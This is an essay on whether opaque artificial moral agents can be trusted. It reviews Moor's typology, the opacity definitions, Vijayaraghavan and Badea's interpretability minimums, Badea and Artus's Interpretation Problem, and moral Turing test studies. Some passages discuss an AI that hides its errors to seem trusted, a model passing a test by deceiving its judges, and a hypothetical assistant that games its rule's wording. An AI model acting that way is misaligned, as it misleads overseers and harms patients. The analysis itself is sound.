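# Trustworthy artificial moral agents without transparency, and what opacity does to assessing and reducing their risks

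## The question and its terms: moral agents, opacity and trust

An artificial moral agent is a program that makes or carries out morally significant decisions with some independence. Software that advises a court on bail or steers a driverless car can be one. The term doesn't imply that the program is conscious or can be blamed. Many of these programs are trained neural networks, and nobody, including their builders, can explain in detail how such a network reaches a particular decision. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a program like that can deserve trust. The people who assess, audit and correct it face a more practical problem, because they have to do this work without a detailed explanation of its decisions.

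Suppose a hospital has one free place on tomorrow's surgical list and two patients who need it. A program trained on several hundred thousand old patient records scores them both, and the patient with the higher score gets the place. The other patient's daughter asks why her father wasn't chosen. The surgeon does not know, and the hospital's computer department has only the score and the time it appeared. The company that built the program can describe how it trained the model and how often the model's forecasts came true last year, but its engineers cannot say what about her father led to his lower score.

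Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) raised a very similar case in *Why Machine Ethics?*. Allen had driven from Texas to California, and when he tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast, his credit card company's computer refused the card. He telephoned the company, and a human agent listened to his explanation and removed the flag. The three then asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. The card refusal was easy to explain (a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with no trail of purchases leading there), and Allen could reach someone with the power to overrule the computer by phone. The daughter at the hospital might also find someone to overrule the program, but nobody will be able to tell her why it made its decision.

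### What counts as a moral agent

Allen and colleagues put aside the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical and aimed to get artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents". They thought anyone could pursue this project whatever they believed about machine minds, a subject on which their own opinions differed. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, likewise define such an agent as a program that can act or decide in a "moral" way with a degree of autonomy, and they tie autonomy to how far a human can step in and change a decision. By that measure, the same hospital program has much more autonomy with a surgeon who never looks past the score than with one who often overrules it.

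The usual classification of moral agents comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) describes four kinds. The weakest is the ethical impact agent, whose actions do good or harm, intended or not. Even a digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots that they are too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are his prime example. He recommended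 explicit agents as the target for research. Vijayaraghavan and Badea also leave out full agents.

A trained network is hard to classify in this scheme. Nobody wrote a moral principle into the hospital program, so it does not look like an explicit agent, while a language model that discusses duties and consequences fluently does, whatever happens inside it. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that an explicit agent might only act as if it had general principles, and that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. This matters a lot for opaque systems, because acting from a principle and merely conforming to it can produce the same outputs, and telling them apart would require examining the process that produces them.

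Builders have roughly three ways to put morality into such an agent. A top-down design starts from a set of principles or a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by the overall welfare they produce. A bottom-up design starts without a framework and learns from its environment, for instance from examples of human decisions. A hybrid design combines the two. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, pointed out that different strategies call for different criteria of success.

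The choice depends a good deal on how much the designers can foresee. Yale Scientific, a magazine, gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can anticipate that a patient will refuse medicine and program the response directly, as long as the robot's autonomy is narrow enough for them to think of every such situation. Past that point, they need a machine that can judge cases they never considered, and learning becomes attractive. Colin Allen argued in an article on a website of the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) that moral agency itself is a hybrid whose parts often work on different time scales: people can ask some questions before they act, and return to the others afterwards, hoping to do better next time. He thought machines that sophisticated were a long way off.

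People can read written rules, but reading a rule is not enough to predict how a machine will apply it. Moor gives the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Taken literally, the law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm. A developer can also train a network to follow a written list of principles. The resulting system is top-down in its aims, but nobody can directly read how the network applies the principles.

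### Why a trained network is opaque

Opacity is the condition in which people cannot see or understand how a system reaches its decisions. In a neural network it begins with the arithmetic. Each unit of the network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The weights start out more or less arbitrary. Training feeds an example through the network, compares the output with the recorded answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the network produces good scores, although no engineer chose any of the weights.

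No line of code therefore contains the rule "prefer the patient with better kidney function". If the network has anything like that rule, it is probably spread across many weights that are also used in other calculations. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) gives the example of a hiring algorithm whose result may well change because of good reference letters, even though the code never mentions them.

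Such complexity is only one source of opacity. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates it from deliberate secrecy by companies or states, and from technical illiteracy, which means that most people lack the training to understand an algorithm. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, draw the same distinctions and add that owners keep algorithms secret to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming the system. These sources of opacity call for different remedies. A court order can end secrecy and a hired expert can make up for a client's lack of training, but neither helps when even experts cannot follow the computation. The daughter at the hospital may well face all three obstacles in turn.

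The third obstacle existed before machine learning, which makes it much worse. Allen and colleagues noted in 2006 that hundreds of engineers work on separate modules of a single machine, so perhaps no person or group fully understands how the whole machine will respond to new inputs.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives a more exact definition from the philosophy of computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X does not know at t all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to X when X's own nature makes that knowledge impossible. Ordinary opacity can vary between people and end over time. A computation too fast and complex for any person or group to check may be essentially opaque to humans. Hayes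 and colleagues conclude that, by Humphreys's definition, machine-learning systems of great scale and speed are almost inescapably opaque.

That standard may be too high. Hardly anyone wants to know every relevant step, and which steps are relevant depends on what the inquirer wants to find out. Hayes and colleagues therefore lean towards the philosopher Claus Beisbart's view of opacity as resistance to inquiry: a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists would find it difficult to know and understand why an outcome arose. Vaassen defines opacity in terms of causal explanation. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. She can grasp such an explanation without knowing the mechanism, just as someone can know that moving a volume switch makes the sound louder without knowing how. On this account,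 the daughter would be far better off if she learned that one old blood test had determined the outcome, even if nobody ever traced how the model's weights produced it.

Vaassen reports an objection by Zerilli and colleagues that demanding full transparency from machines looks like a double standard, because people rely on judges and committees without understanding how their brains work. The objection succeeds against a demand for every detail, but it is weaker against a demand for the kind of reasons a committee normally gives, such as "the references were unconvincing". Those reasons are given in terms of beliefs and aims, and many writers deny that present algorithms have any to report.

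### What can be transparent, and to whom

Transparency is the opposite of opacity, and the term means little until we specify what is transparent, to whom, and for what purpose. For Hayes and colleagues, some X is transparent to an audience A when relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to A, and is sufficient for A's purpose P. With an artificial moral agent, X can be at least four things.

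Transparency can apply to four things. The first is the model's internals, meaning its weights and the calculations that run on them. The second is its chain of thought, the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. The third is the records of its development, such as the sources of the training data and the results of tests. The fourth is the logs of its use, which record what the system received, what it did and who overrode it. A log might show that the hospital program scored the father on a blood test from the wrong month, and the development records might show that the training data included very few patients his age. Either fact could be more useful to the family than the weights. Hayes and colleagues hold that complete transparency of the algorithm itself is not always necessary, or sufficient, for accountability.

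Interpretability refers both to methods for understanding what happens inside a model and to building models simple enough for people to understand directly. Vijayaraghavan and Badea propose a minimum level of it for each type of moral agent. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that someone, or often a second model, produces afterward, and it may not describe the real cause. This is a danger because, as Vaassen notes from empirical work, people trust decisions more when they receive a *plausible* explanation. A false explanation that sounds right could also increase their trust.

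Having access to a system is different from understanding it. Someone with black-box access can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs, while someone with white-box access can also inspect and work on its internals, including the weights. Vijayaraghavan and Badea use the terms differently, calling a model a "black box" if nobody can follow its reasoning and a "white box" if it explains itself. The company's engineers have complete white-box access to a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and the reader would still have to work out where in it to find turbulence or temperature. From here on, both terms refer only to access.

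### Relying on a machine and trusting it

Most philosophers think that trust requires something more than reliance, but they disagree about what. People who rely on an alarm clock are annoyed when it fails, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), took the possibility of betrayal, rather than just disappointment, as a mark of trust, and held that to trust someone is to depend on her goodwill. Katherine Hawley, in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), argued instead that trusting a person to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it.

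Machines seem to lack every quality proposed as a requirement for trust. Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what it does, so people can rely on it but cannot, properly speaking, trust it. The argument is strong if trust is what Baier or Hawley says it is. It also makes opacity irrelevant, because a fully readable program would have no goodwill either. People who ask whether to trust a system they cannot see into must therefore be worried about something else.

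Writers on artificial moral agents mostly use a thinner notion of trust. Vijayaraghavan and Badea list several meanings, including confidence that the agent will decide correctly and the consistency of its decisions in certain situations, and these two come close to reliability. Allen and colleagues ask for confidence that a machine's behaviour "satisfies appropriate norms". From here on, this report uses "trustworthy" in this thinner sense: a system is trustworthy for a stated task if it deserves people's reliance for it, whether or not anyone can show that it does. Reliabilists about trust go further and hold that dependable success can justify trust without any explanation of how the system works.

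### Three questions

Under this definition, a system can deserve trust without anyone knowing it. It is therefore useful to ask separately whether a system is reliable, whether anyone has good grounds to believe it is, and whether people can find and repair its failures. Reliability here means how consistently the system behaves acceptably under stated conditions. Grounds for trust are the evidence that justifies relying on it.

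Suppose two hospitals with very similar patients install identical copies of the surgical program, and the program is very good. The first hospital ran its copy silently for a year beside its surgeons and compared the forecasts with what happened to the patients. The second bought the program because of a brochure and started using it last Monday. The copies are equally reliable, but only the first hospital has grounds to think so, while the second was lucky to get a good program. Neither hospital has looked inside the model, so evidence about behaviour can provide at least some grounds for thinking a program is reliable even when its internals are opaque.

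It is harder to tell how widely such evidence applies, as Moor's "Goodman agent" shows. This hypothetical program compares dates but stores only the last two digits of the year. It works perfectly on dates in the late twentieth century, but treats dates after 2000 as earlier than those. Someone who tested it in 1998 on thousands of past dates would have found no errors and wrongly expected it to work in 2001. A programmer who read the code could have spotted the flaw quickly. A record supports conclusions about conditions similar to those that produced it, and with an opaque system it is often unclear which conditions are similar in the relevant ways.

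The same bug is easy to repair because the programmer can find the two-digit field and give it four digits. Moor relies on this sort of repair when he answers the worry that nobody can hold a robot responsible. He replies that people can treat the robot as the cause of the harm and fix it so that it acts better in future. A trained network has no such field to correct. Its developers can retrain it on better examples and check whether the outputs improve, but if they don't know what caused the fault, they may fix it only in the cases they test. Vaassen grants that an algorithm is harder to adjust when nobody knows how it works, but insists that an opaque one could in principle do its job perfectly.

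Good answers to all three questions would still not settle whether to hand over a decision. Vaassen argues that even a reliable and fair algorithm can leave a job applicant unable to tell what she could change to succeed next time, which damages her ability to plan her life. Moor adds that a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what someone should have for her next meal, but she would probably still prefer to choose for herself.

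## The proposal that opaque moral agents can be trusted in narrow tasks

In a 2023 preprint, published in revised form in the journal *AI and Ethics* in July 2024, Vijayaraghavan and Badea argue that people can trust some moral agents without seeing how they decide. They conclude that developers can create trustworthy moral agents "without any level of transparency", at least for narrow and well-defined tasks, but that opacity makes it much harder to assess such agents rigorously and to reduce their risks. These conclusions are compatible because an agent can be reliable even if no one can check its reliability.

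The paper is conceptual and draws on other researchers' results. Vijayaraghavan and Badea describe their recommendations as general safety rules based on limited evidence and expect to revise them.

### From memorised answers to a built-in framework

Suppose a hospital trains a triage assistant for its emergency department on 200,000 past decisions by nurses, without giving it any principles. The assistant assigns each patient to one of five categories of urgency based on symptoms and vital signs. If it matched the nurses on every past case, it would pass a moral Turing test, which judges a machine only by its answers. Vijayaraghavan and Badea grant that memorising answers could count as a kind of moral learning, since nobody has a universal definition of morality. But their first premise is that memorising doesn't guarantee how the assistant will classify a patient unlike any in the records.

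More examples may not help much, because the records contain the nurses' decisions without the reasons. A nurse might have moved a quiet teenager up the queue because she suspected abuse at home. The developers could add the reason to each example, so that the assistant learns from an input, an output and an intention. Vijayaraghavan and Badea doubt that anyone could collect enough such examples, because intentions vary between cultures and change over time. They allow an exception when the developers define the context in advance and set an acceptable level of error. Their case for narrow tasks depends heavily on this exception.

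The second premise concerns top-down agents. If the hospital builds in the principle that the most urgent patient goes first, regardless of ability to pay, an assessor can work out what the principle implies for a given patient and compare this with the assistant's answer, without inspecting the model's internals. Vijayaraghavan and Badea think such a framework gives a steadier standard than comparison with individual people, who disagree with one another.

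A fixed framework will miss some situations, however, so Vijayaraghavan and Badea prefer a hybrid. Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many sequences of actions and learns which earn the most reward. The developers' principles limit what the agent may do, and it learns freely within those limits. Vijayaraghavan and Badea point to an agent by Svegliato and colleagues that considers all its earlier decision states when making its final decision.

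The agent also has to learn the *right* principles. Medical records reflect past inequalities, and a model can pick up a stand-in for race even if developers remove race from the data. Vijayaraghavan and Badea therefore want developers to check the agent's behaviour across subgroups of the population. A low overall error rate can hide a serious fault in how the agent treats one group. If the triage assistant misjudges 200 of 10,000 patients, its overall error rate is 2%. But if 300 of those patients are on dialysis and 60 of the errors fall on them, the error rate is 20% for dialysis patients and about 1.4% for everyone else.

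Vijayaraghavan and Badea conclude that people can trust opaque agents whose "power or scale is well-tuned to their purpose". Their preprint had "level of capacity" instead of "power or scale". The change broadens the claim, because in both versions scale covers the size of the model, its ability to act in the world, and the number of people and other agents who interact with it.

The journal version adds two examples of failure. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a bottom-up agent, was safe until social media users exploited it and got it to produce racist replies. Google's Gemini, which had a top-down goal of showing diverse people, generated historically inaccurate pictures. Tay fits Vijayaraghavan and Badea's advice against bottom-up agents, but Gemini fits their position less well because its built-in goal caused the inaccuracies.

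### The Interpretation Problem

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, give a general explanation of why built-in goals misfire. Any rule or goal can be interpreted in an unlimited number of ways, and a clever machine may find an interpretation that fits the words but that its makers would reject. Badea and Artus call this the Interpretation Problem. They take the idea from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A second rule that explains how to apply the first also needs interpreting, and so on endlessly.

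Badea and Artus's best example comes from American football. Players once linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The rules did not forbid this "flying wedge", and it scored touchdowns, but it was dangerous and dull to watch. The authorities banned it because it went against the point of the game, which was to display skill and flair, although the rules mention neither. Badea and Artus add that people may not know they value something until a new tactic threatens it. If so, people writing a moral rule-book for machines could not list everything they care about, however long they worked at it.

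Since more rules won't solve the problem, Badea and Artus recommend giving the machine explicit values, such as honesty, that take priority over its practical goals. They distinguish mistakes of intention, which concern what the agent ought to aim at or avoid, from instrumental mistakes, which concern the facts. A triage assistant makes a mistake of intention if it ranks patients by how quickly it can process them, and an instrumental mistake if it relies on a faulty blood-pressure cuff. Either mistake can send the same patient to the back of the queue. If the assistant is opaque, the hospital can't tell from the patient's place in the queue which mistake occurred, so it doesn't know whether to change the assistant's objective or replace the cuff. This is an example of the difficulty with risk mitigation that Vijayaraghavan and Badea describe.

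Vijayaraghavan and Badea accordingly recommend keeping the moral objective as separate as possible from the performance objective. Suppose one version of the assistant scores 95 for speed and accuracy and 60 for compliance with the hospital's principles, while another scores 78 and 77. Both total 155, so a developer needs the separate scores to tell them apart. In practice, though, the two objectives are hard to separate fully, because a triage assistant that misses a heart attack has failed at its task and has also failed the patient morally.

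One of the remedies that Badea and Artus propose is to use "relational" values such as being trusted, which developers can measure by asking people. But a machine that aims to be trusted by its trainers might achieve this by being honest or by hiding its errors well. The Interpretation Problem applies to this goal as much as to any other, and opacity would make it difficult to detect that a machine was hiding its errors. Badea and Artus hope to minimise the problem's effects, and do not claim to have eliminated it.

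### More power, more exposure

Chess and poker programs can find surprising strategies without hurting anyone, because their actions affect nothing beyond the game. Badea and Artus generalise from this, arguing that people's exposure to the Interpretation Problem is proportional to the machine's causal connection to the world. They call this the Law of Interpretative Exposure, or the Artus-Badea law. They give no unit for either quantity, so the law is best read as saying only that exposure increases with causal connection.

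The practical advice is to give an agent only as much causal power as its reasoning can handle. Badea and Artus mention the view that the most power an agent can safely start with is that of an adviser, which recommends actions but does not take them.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea restate the law in terms of scale, saying that greater scale gives an agent more causal power and so more exposure to risk. The restatement is useful but looser, because a very large model that only plays poker has little causal power, while a tiny program that controls a ventilator has a great deal. Their own example works because scale there means the number of users. Someone who builds an agent to sort the day's news by how cheerful it is, and uses it alone, probably affects nobody else. Selling it to the public may help create echo chambers and divide whole populations.

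The journal version concludes that the more power an agent has and the wider its potential user base, the higher the minimum level of interpretability it needs. It names this rule the Interpretability Corollary. The preprint states the same rule without the name and calls it common sense.

### The four levels and the recommended minimums

Vijayaraghavan and Badea treat interpretability mainly as a tool for finding and correcting errors. They divide it into four levels, ordered by how hard each is to build into an agent, though they admit that the order is loose. The examples in the right-hand column apply their levels to the triage assistant.

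| Level | What people can learn | The triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Only inputs and outputs | Staff see the urgency category |
| Post-hoc explanation | An account of the decision from outside the model, often from a second model | A second program attributes the category to low blood pressure |
| Algorithmic transparency | A formal understanding of how the agent learns, or provable or probable limits on its behaviour | Engineers can show that some categories are impossible for patients with very low oxygen |
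| Decomposability | An intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision | Staff can follow how the assistant moved from symptoms to category |

"Black box" here means what Vijayaraghavan and Badea mean by it, a model that nobody can follow. They first define algorithmic transparency as a formal understanding of the agent's learning process, but later treat it as a set of logical rules or probabilistic limits on what the agent does. An engineer could impose such rules or limits without understanding how the agent learns, for instance by placing a simple filter after an opaque model.

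Their recommended minimums depend on the agent's construction. Several rows can apply to one agent.

| Kind of agent | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Opaque agent that people are to trust | Explanations or decision trajectories that stay consistent across important subgroups |
| Single-purpose agent | Algorithmic guarantees of behaviour |
| General-purpose agent | The same guarantees, plus explanations during processing or decomposability for each task |
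| Many agents working together | Strong guarantees for individual agents, combined into guarantees for the group |
| Very large individual agent | Strong algorithmic guarantees; where nobody can prove them, probabilistic guarantees or explanations in words |
| Agent with several kinds of stakeholder | Explanations in algorithmic and textual form, suited to each stakeholder |

A decision trajectory is the sequence of states and actions through which an agent reaches its result. For systems of many agents, Vijayaraghavan and Badea assume for simplicity that all agents cooperate and that their interactions have no unpredictable effects. This is a strong assumption, because unpredictable interaction is a large part of what makes such systems risky.

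The preprint has the same minimums as the journal version. Apart from the named corollary and the two chatbot failures, the journal version mainly adds a discussion of whether these programs are "true" moral agents. Vijayaraghavan and Badea answer with a functional test of whether the agent interacts with its environment, has some independence, and adapts. An account of why moral decisions are difficult to explain also replaces the preprint's remark that AI will likely never fully automate real-world decisions.

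### When the triage assistant takes on more work

The triage assistant in its first form, a hybrid with the hospital's principles built in, does one job, and a nurse confirms each category. Before using it, the hospital checks that its explanations are about as consistent for dialysis patients, children and people who speak little English as for everyone else. The engineers add a rule outside the model that keeps patients whose blood oxygen is below 90% out of the two least urgent categories. They also run the assistant for a year without acting on its output, to estimate how often it puts seriously ill people in a category that isn't urgent enough. Under the recommendations above, these measures are roughly what a single-purpose agent needs, even though nobody can explain how the network arrives at a category.

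After two good years, the hospital gives the assistant a much larger language model and more to do. It now orders tests, assigns beds, drafts discharge letters and answers relatives' questions, often without a nurse. Its principle is still that the most urgent patient goes first. One night it frees a bed for a woman with a serious infection by discharging an elderly man who has nearly recovered but lives alone with broken heating. The staff are horrified, even though the decision fits the principle as written.

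The oxygen rule still holds, but neither it nor the two years of triage results covers discharging patients. The new assistant can also go wrong in far more ways. The old one chose one of five categories, so its developers could examine every possible answer for a given patient. If the new one chooses among five actions at each of six steps, it can follow 5⁶ = 15,625 paths, and many of them may be morally acceptable. Vijayaraghavan and Badea would now want step-by-step explanations for each task, because these would let staff spot the bad discharge before the man reached the street.

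They also give reasons to doubt that good average performance would carry over. Ganguli and colleagues, whom they cite, found that a model's performance on a specific task can change abruptly as the model grows, even while its performance across many tasks improves smoothly. Users also ultimately decide an agent's purpose. A nurse who starts asking the original, single-purpose assistant whom to send home has widened its purpose without any change to the code. A hospital that relies on the argument for narrow tasks therefore has to keep the task narrow, which requires supervising the staff as well as the model.

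### How much transparency remains

The claim that trust is possible "without any level of transparency" is stronger than the argument for it, partly because of how Vijayaraghavan and Badea define the term. They reserve "transparency" for models that explain themselves and use "interpretability" to cover post-hoc explanations as well, so an opaque agent with a post-hoc explanation has no transparency. But they also write that developers can create sufficiently trusted agents "without interpretability", which conflicts with their own minimum requirement of consistent explanations or decision trajectories for opaque agents. Earlier in the paper, they even assume that every decision requiring moral consideration is potentially high-stakes and needs some form of interpretability.

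Their second premise relies on another kind of transparency. An assessor can compare the triage assistant with its framework only if she knows the framework, which she learns from the hospital's records of how the developers built the assistant. A decision trajectory also provides transparency, because it is a log of the agent's use. A language model's written reasoning could provide a further, partial view. The agent's internals are opaque, but people know a good deal about its design and conduct. The argument therefore supports the more modest claim that, for some narrow tasks, people can do without transparency of the internals if they have enough transparency of other kinds.

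A single-purpose agent is the best candidate for trust without transparency, yet its recommended minimum, algorithmic guarantees, is one level above the minimum for a trustworthy black box. These recommendations are consistent if the guarantees can come from outside the model, like the oxygen rule or a statistical limit on errors. If the guarantees require a formal understanding of how the network learned, hardly any opaque agent would qualify, even for a narrow task.

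Consistency is also a weak test of an explanation. A second program that attributed every decision to low blood pressure would be perfectly consistent across all subgroups, but its explanations would be useless. An explanation has to match what the model does. The hospital can check this to some extent with black-box access, by changing the blood pressure in a patient's record and seeing whether the category changes. Vijayaraghavan and Badea mention fidelity among the measures that researchers use for post-hoc explanations, but the minimum they state requires only consistency.

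### Whether a built-in framework survives training

The second premise conflates two uses of a moral framework. Assessors can use it as a standard for judging an agent's answers, and developers hope it will also guide the agent's behaviour, including in untested cases. Assessors can apply the standard to any agent. For example, the hospital could check the answers of the bottom-up assistant, which was trained only on the nurses' decisions, against the same written principles and count the disagreements. If top-down and hybrid agents deserve more trust than that assistant, it must be because the framework influences what they do.

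The effect of a moral framework on an opaque agent depends on how developers implement it. Training cannot change a rule that sits outside the network, such as a limit on oxygen. The rule still depends on correct inputs, however. "Never discharge a vulnerable patient" needs a model to decide who is vulnerable, and if that model is a trained network, the decision is opaque too. Developers can also put the framework into the reward or the training examples. Training then favours behaviour that satisfies the framework in the training cases, but many different internal rules could produce this behaviour. An assistant might learn to put the most urgent patient first, or the patient whose notes look most urgent. Both rules would give the same result when the notes reflect the patients' conditions, but the second could rank a dying woman too low if a hurried doctor wrote very short notes about her.

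Badea and Artus give theoretical grounds for expecting such trouble, since they hold that no representation of a rule fixes its meaning. They sensibly recommend examining the agent's behaviour and adjusting it repeatedly, but the adjustment also depends on which cases the developers examine. Neither they nor Vijayaraghavan and Badea report an experiment that measures how far a built-in framework still governs a network after training. Without such evidence for a particular agent, the recommendation of top-down and hybrid designs is reasonable as a design preference, but it is weak grounds for trusting a system because its maker says it has principles.

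### The objection that nobody should build moral machines

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject the whole enterprise. They use the term more narrowly than Vijayaraghavan and Badea do, for robots that reason about morality without a human's direct input at the time, and they find none of the usual reasons for building them convincing. A machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack. The human operator decides what to do. The triage assistant in its first form, with a nurse confirming every category, is very similar.

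Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think familiar safety methods are enough if the aim is to prevent harm. Lawn mowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Designers can likewise restrict where people use an unpredictable program. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for "safe robots" and for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object directly to trust in opaque systems. They argue that developers who ask the public to trust an algorithm must open it to scrutiny. Developers who ask for trust in the designers or the development process need, in their view, codes of conduct, standards and certificates, which must also be transparent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also see an inconsistency in the case for moral machines. Its supporters argue that complex robots need morality because nobody can predict what they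 will do, but then expect people to trust those robots.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is mostly a set of separate replies, which disagree with one another on several points. Alan Winfield accepts that explicit moral agents are not inevitable, but says a moratorium on sales seemed premature in 2019 because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. Fabio Fossa argues that Corti proves little because it cannot complete the task without a human. If a hospital fully automates a job that requires moral judgement when people do it, the machine takes on a moral role whether or not anyone planned for this. Fossa also shows why physical safety isn't enough. A care robot might feed a weak but clear-headed patient without ever injuring her, yet continue after she has decided to stop eating, which many people would consider wrong.

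Fossa's case answers the proposal to replace "moral" with "safe" well, but it does not weaken the advice to restrict where people use these machines. On that point van Wynsberghe and Robbins are close to Vijayaraghavan and Badea, who also want an agent's power to fit its purpose. The main disagreement is over whether an agent confined to a narrow task may remain opaque.

In her contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, Erica Neely writes that people trust other people who are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent "because of what they do most of the time". She suspects that this is the right standard for machines too, and that anyone who demands perfection will never trust them. This answers the demand for a flawless moral code, which no human meets, but it is a weaker defence of opacity. Someone who trusts a new nurse knows a lot about how human beings behave, and knows that the nurse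 could lose their licence. They have no comparable background knowledge about a new model. Good behaviour "most of the time" can also hide the kind of failure that matters most, such as one that harms the dialysis patients.

Neely supports calls for transparency and for standards for the researchers who create such machines, and does not defend complete opacity. She says people will need to look at who made a machine, why, and what they programmed it to do. Winfield says an elderly woman at home should be able to ask her care robot why it has just done something, and an ethical robot should also be able to tell her what it would do if she fell. He thinks she may come to trust the robot if it then consistently behaves as she expects, but he doubts that this trust would have much to do with the robot's ethics.

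## The moral Turing test: judging a machine by its answers

People can judge a machine by its answers even when they cannot see how it decides. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that a computer should count as intelligent if a judge who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the idea to ethics in "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" (2000). In their moral Turing test, the judge talks to a human and a machine only about morality. If judges cannot tell which is which, the machine counts as a moral agent by at least some definitions.

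The judges do not have to agree on a moral theory. Someone who thinks only consequences matter and someone who thinks lying is always wrong can both decide whether an answer sounds human. They can also do this without seeing inside the machine, so the test suits a trained network as well as a list of rules.

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw problems with the test themselves. Some people hold that morality lies in what agents do, not in how well they talk about it, so the three described a version in which the judge reads accounts of actions by a human and a machine, with clues to the source removed. A machine could also fail by being too good. If people sometimes lie to avoid embarrassment and the machine never does, judges will soon learn to spot it. In the comparative version, the judge decides which of the two is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

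When judges compare a machine's decisions with a person's, many good decisions can make up for a terrible one. Suppose they compare 100 of its decisions with a nurse's and prefer the machine's in 60. The machine passes, even if one of the other 40 was to leave a patient to die. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must not lose any comparison. But it would still only have to match ordinary human conduct, which is often poor.

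### The case against imitation

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the test because it is based on imitation and a machine could pass by deceiving its judges. A developer who trains a machine to pass will reward whatever convinces the judges, and it may be easier for the machine to learn how decent people talk than to learn what they care about.

The judges can also miss inadequate reasoning. If the triage assistant from the previous section had learned to rank patients by the length of their notes, a language model attached to it could still generate an explanation based on urgency for each correct ranking, and the judges would have no reason to doubt that explanation.

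Arnold and Scheutz also object that a machine that has to pass for human may behave worse than it could. If tired officials grant fewer requests late in the afternoon, a machine that stays equally fair all day might be identified as a machine. This objection is much stronger against the original test than against the comparative one, which allows a machine to be better than people. The objections about deception and reasoning apply to both.

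They propose verification instead. Engineers would design the system for transparency from the start, with explicit norms, and then check that its reasoning will reliably produce the right behaviour. In a care robot, for instance, an inspector could find the rule that it must stop feeding a clear-headed patient who refuses, and trace how the robot applies it.

Inspecting the rule an agent follows is a better test where it is possible, but a trained network has no such rule to find. An organisation that accepts the argument in full would have to give up its opaque agents. To keep them, it needs better behavioural tests, which most later research has tried to supply.

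### How people rate a machine's moral answers

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believe was the first systematic trial of either version. They used ten short descriptions of misconduct, some moral offences and others only breaches of convention. In one, a man follows a passerby into an alley and holds him at gunpoint to get money for drugs. They asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and kept the best answer for each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, answered the same questions. The researchers limited its answers to 600 characters because its first ones were much longer than the students'.

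A sample of American adults, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, then read the ten pairs of answers without being told that a machine had written any of them. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. The 286 people in the final sample rated GPT-4's answers above the students' on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test.

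Next, Aharoni and colleagues told the participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The participants did significantly better than chance, contrary to the researchers' prediction, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality, the problem that led Allen, Varner and Zinser to propose the comparative version.

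Danica Dillion and colleagues chose a harder comparison in a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*. They set advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, against the Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

Such ratings measure how good a piece of moral writing seems to a lay reader who sees it once. This matters because many people now ask chatbots for advice in this way. But almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so in cases like the alley robbery the participants were mainly comparing explanations. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and the cycle of addiction. GPT-4's answers were also about a quarter longer on average (405 characters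 against 324), although Aharoni and colleagues adjusted the line spacing to hide this.

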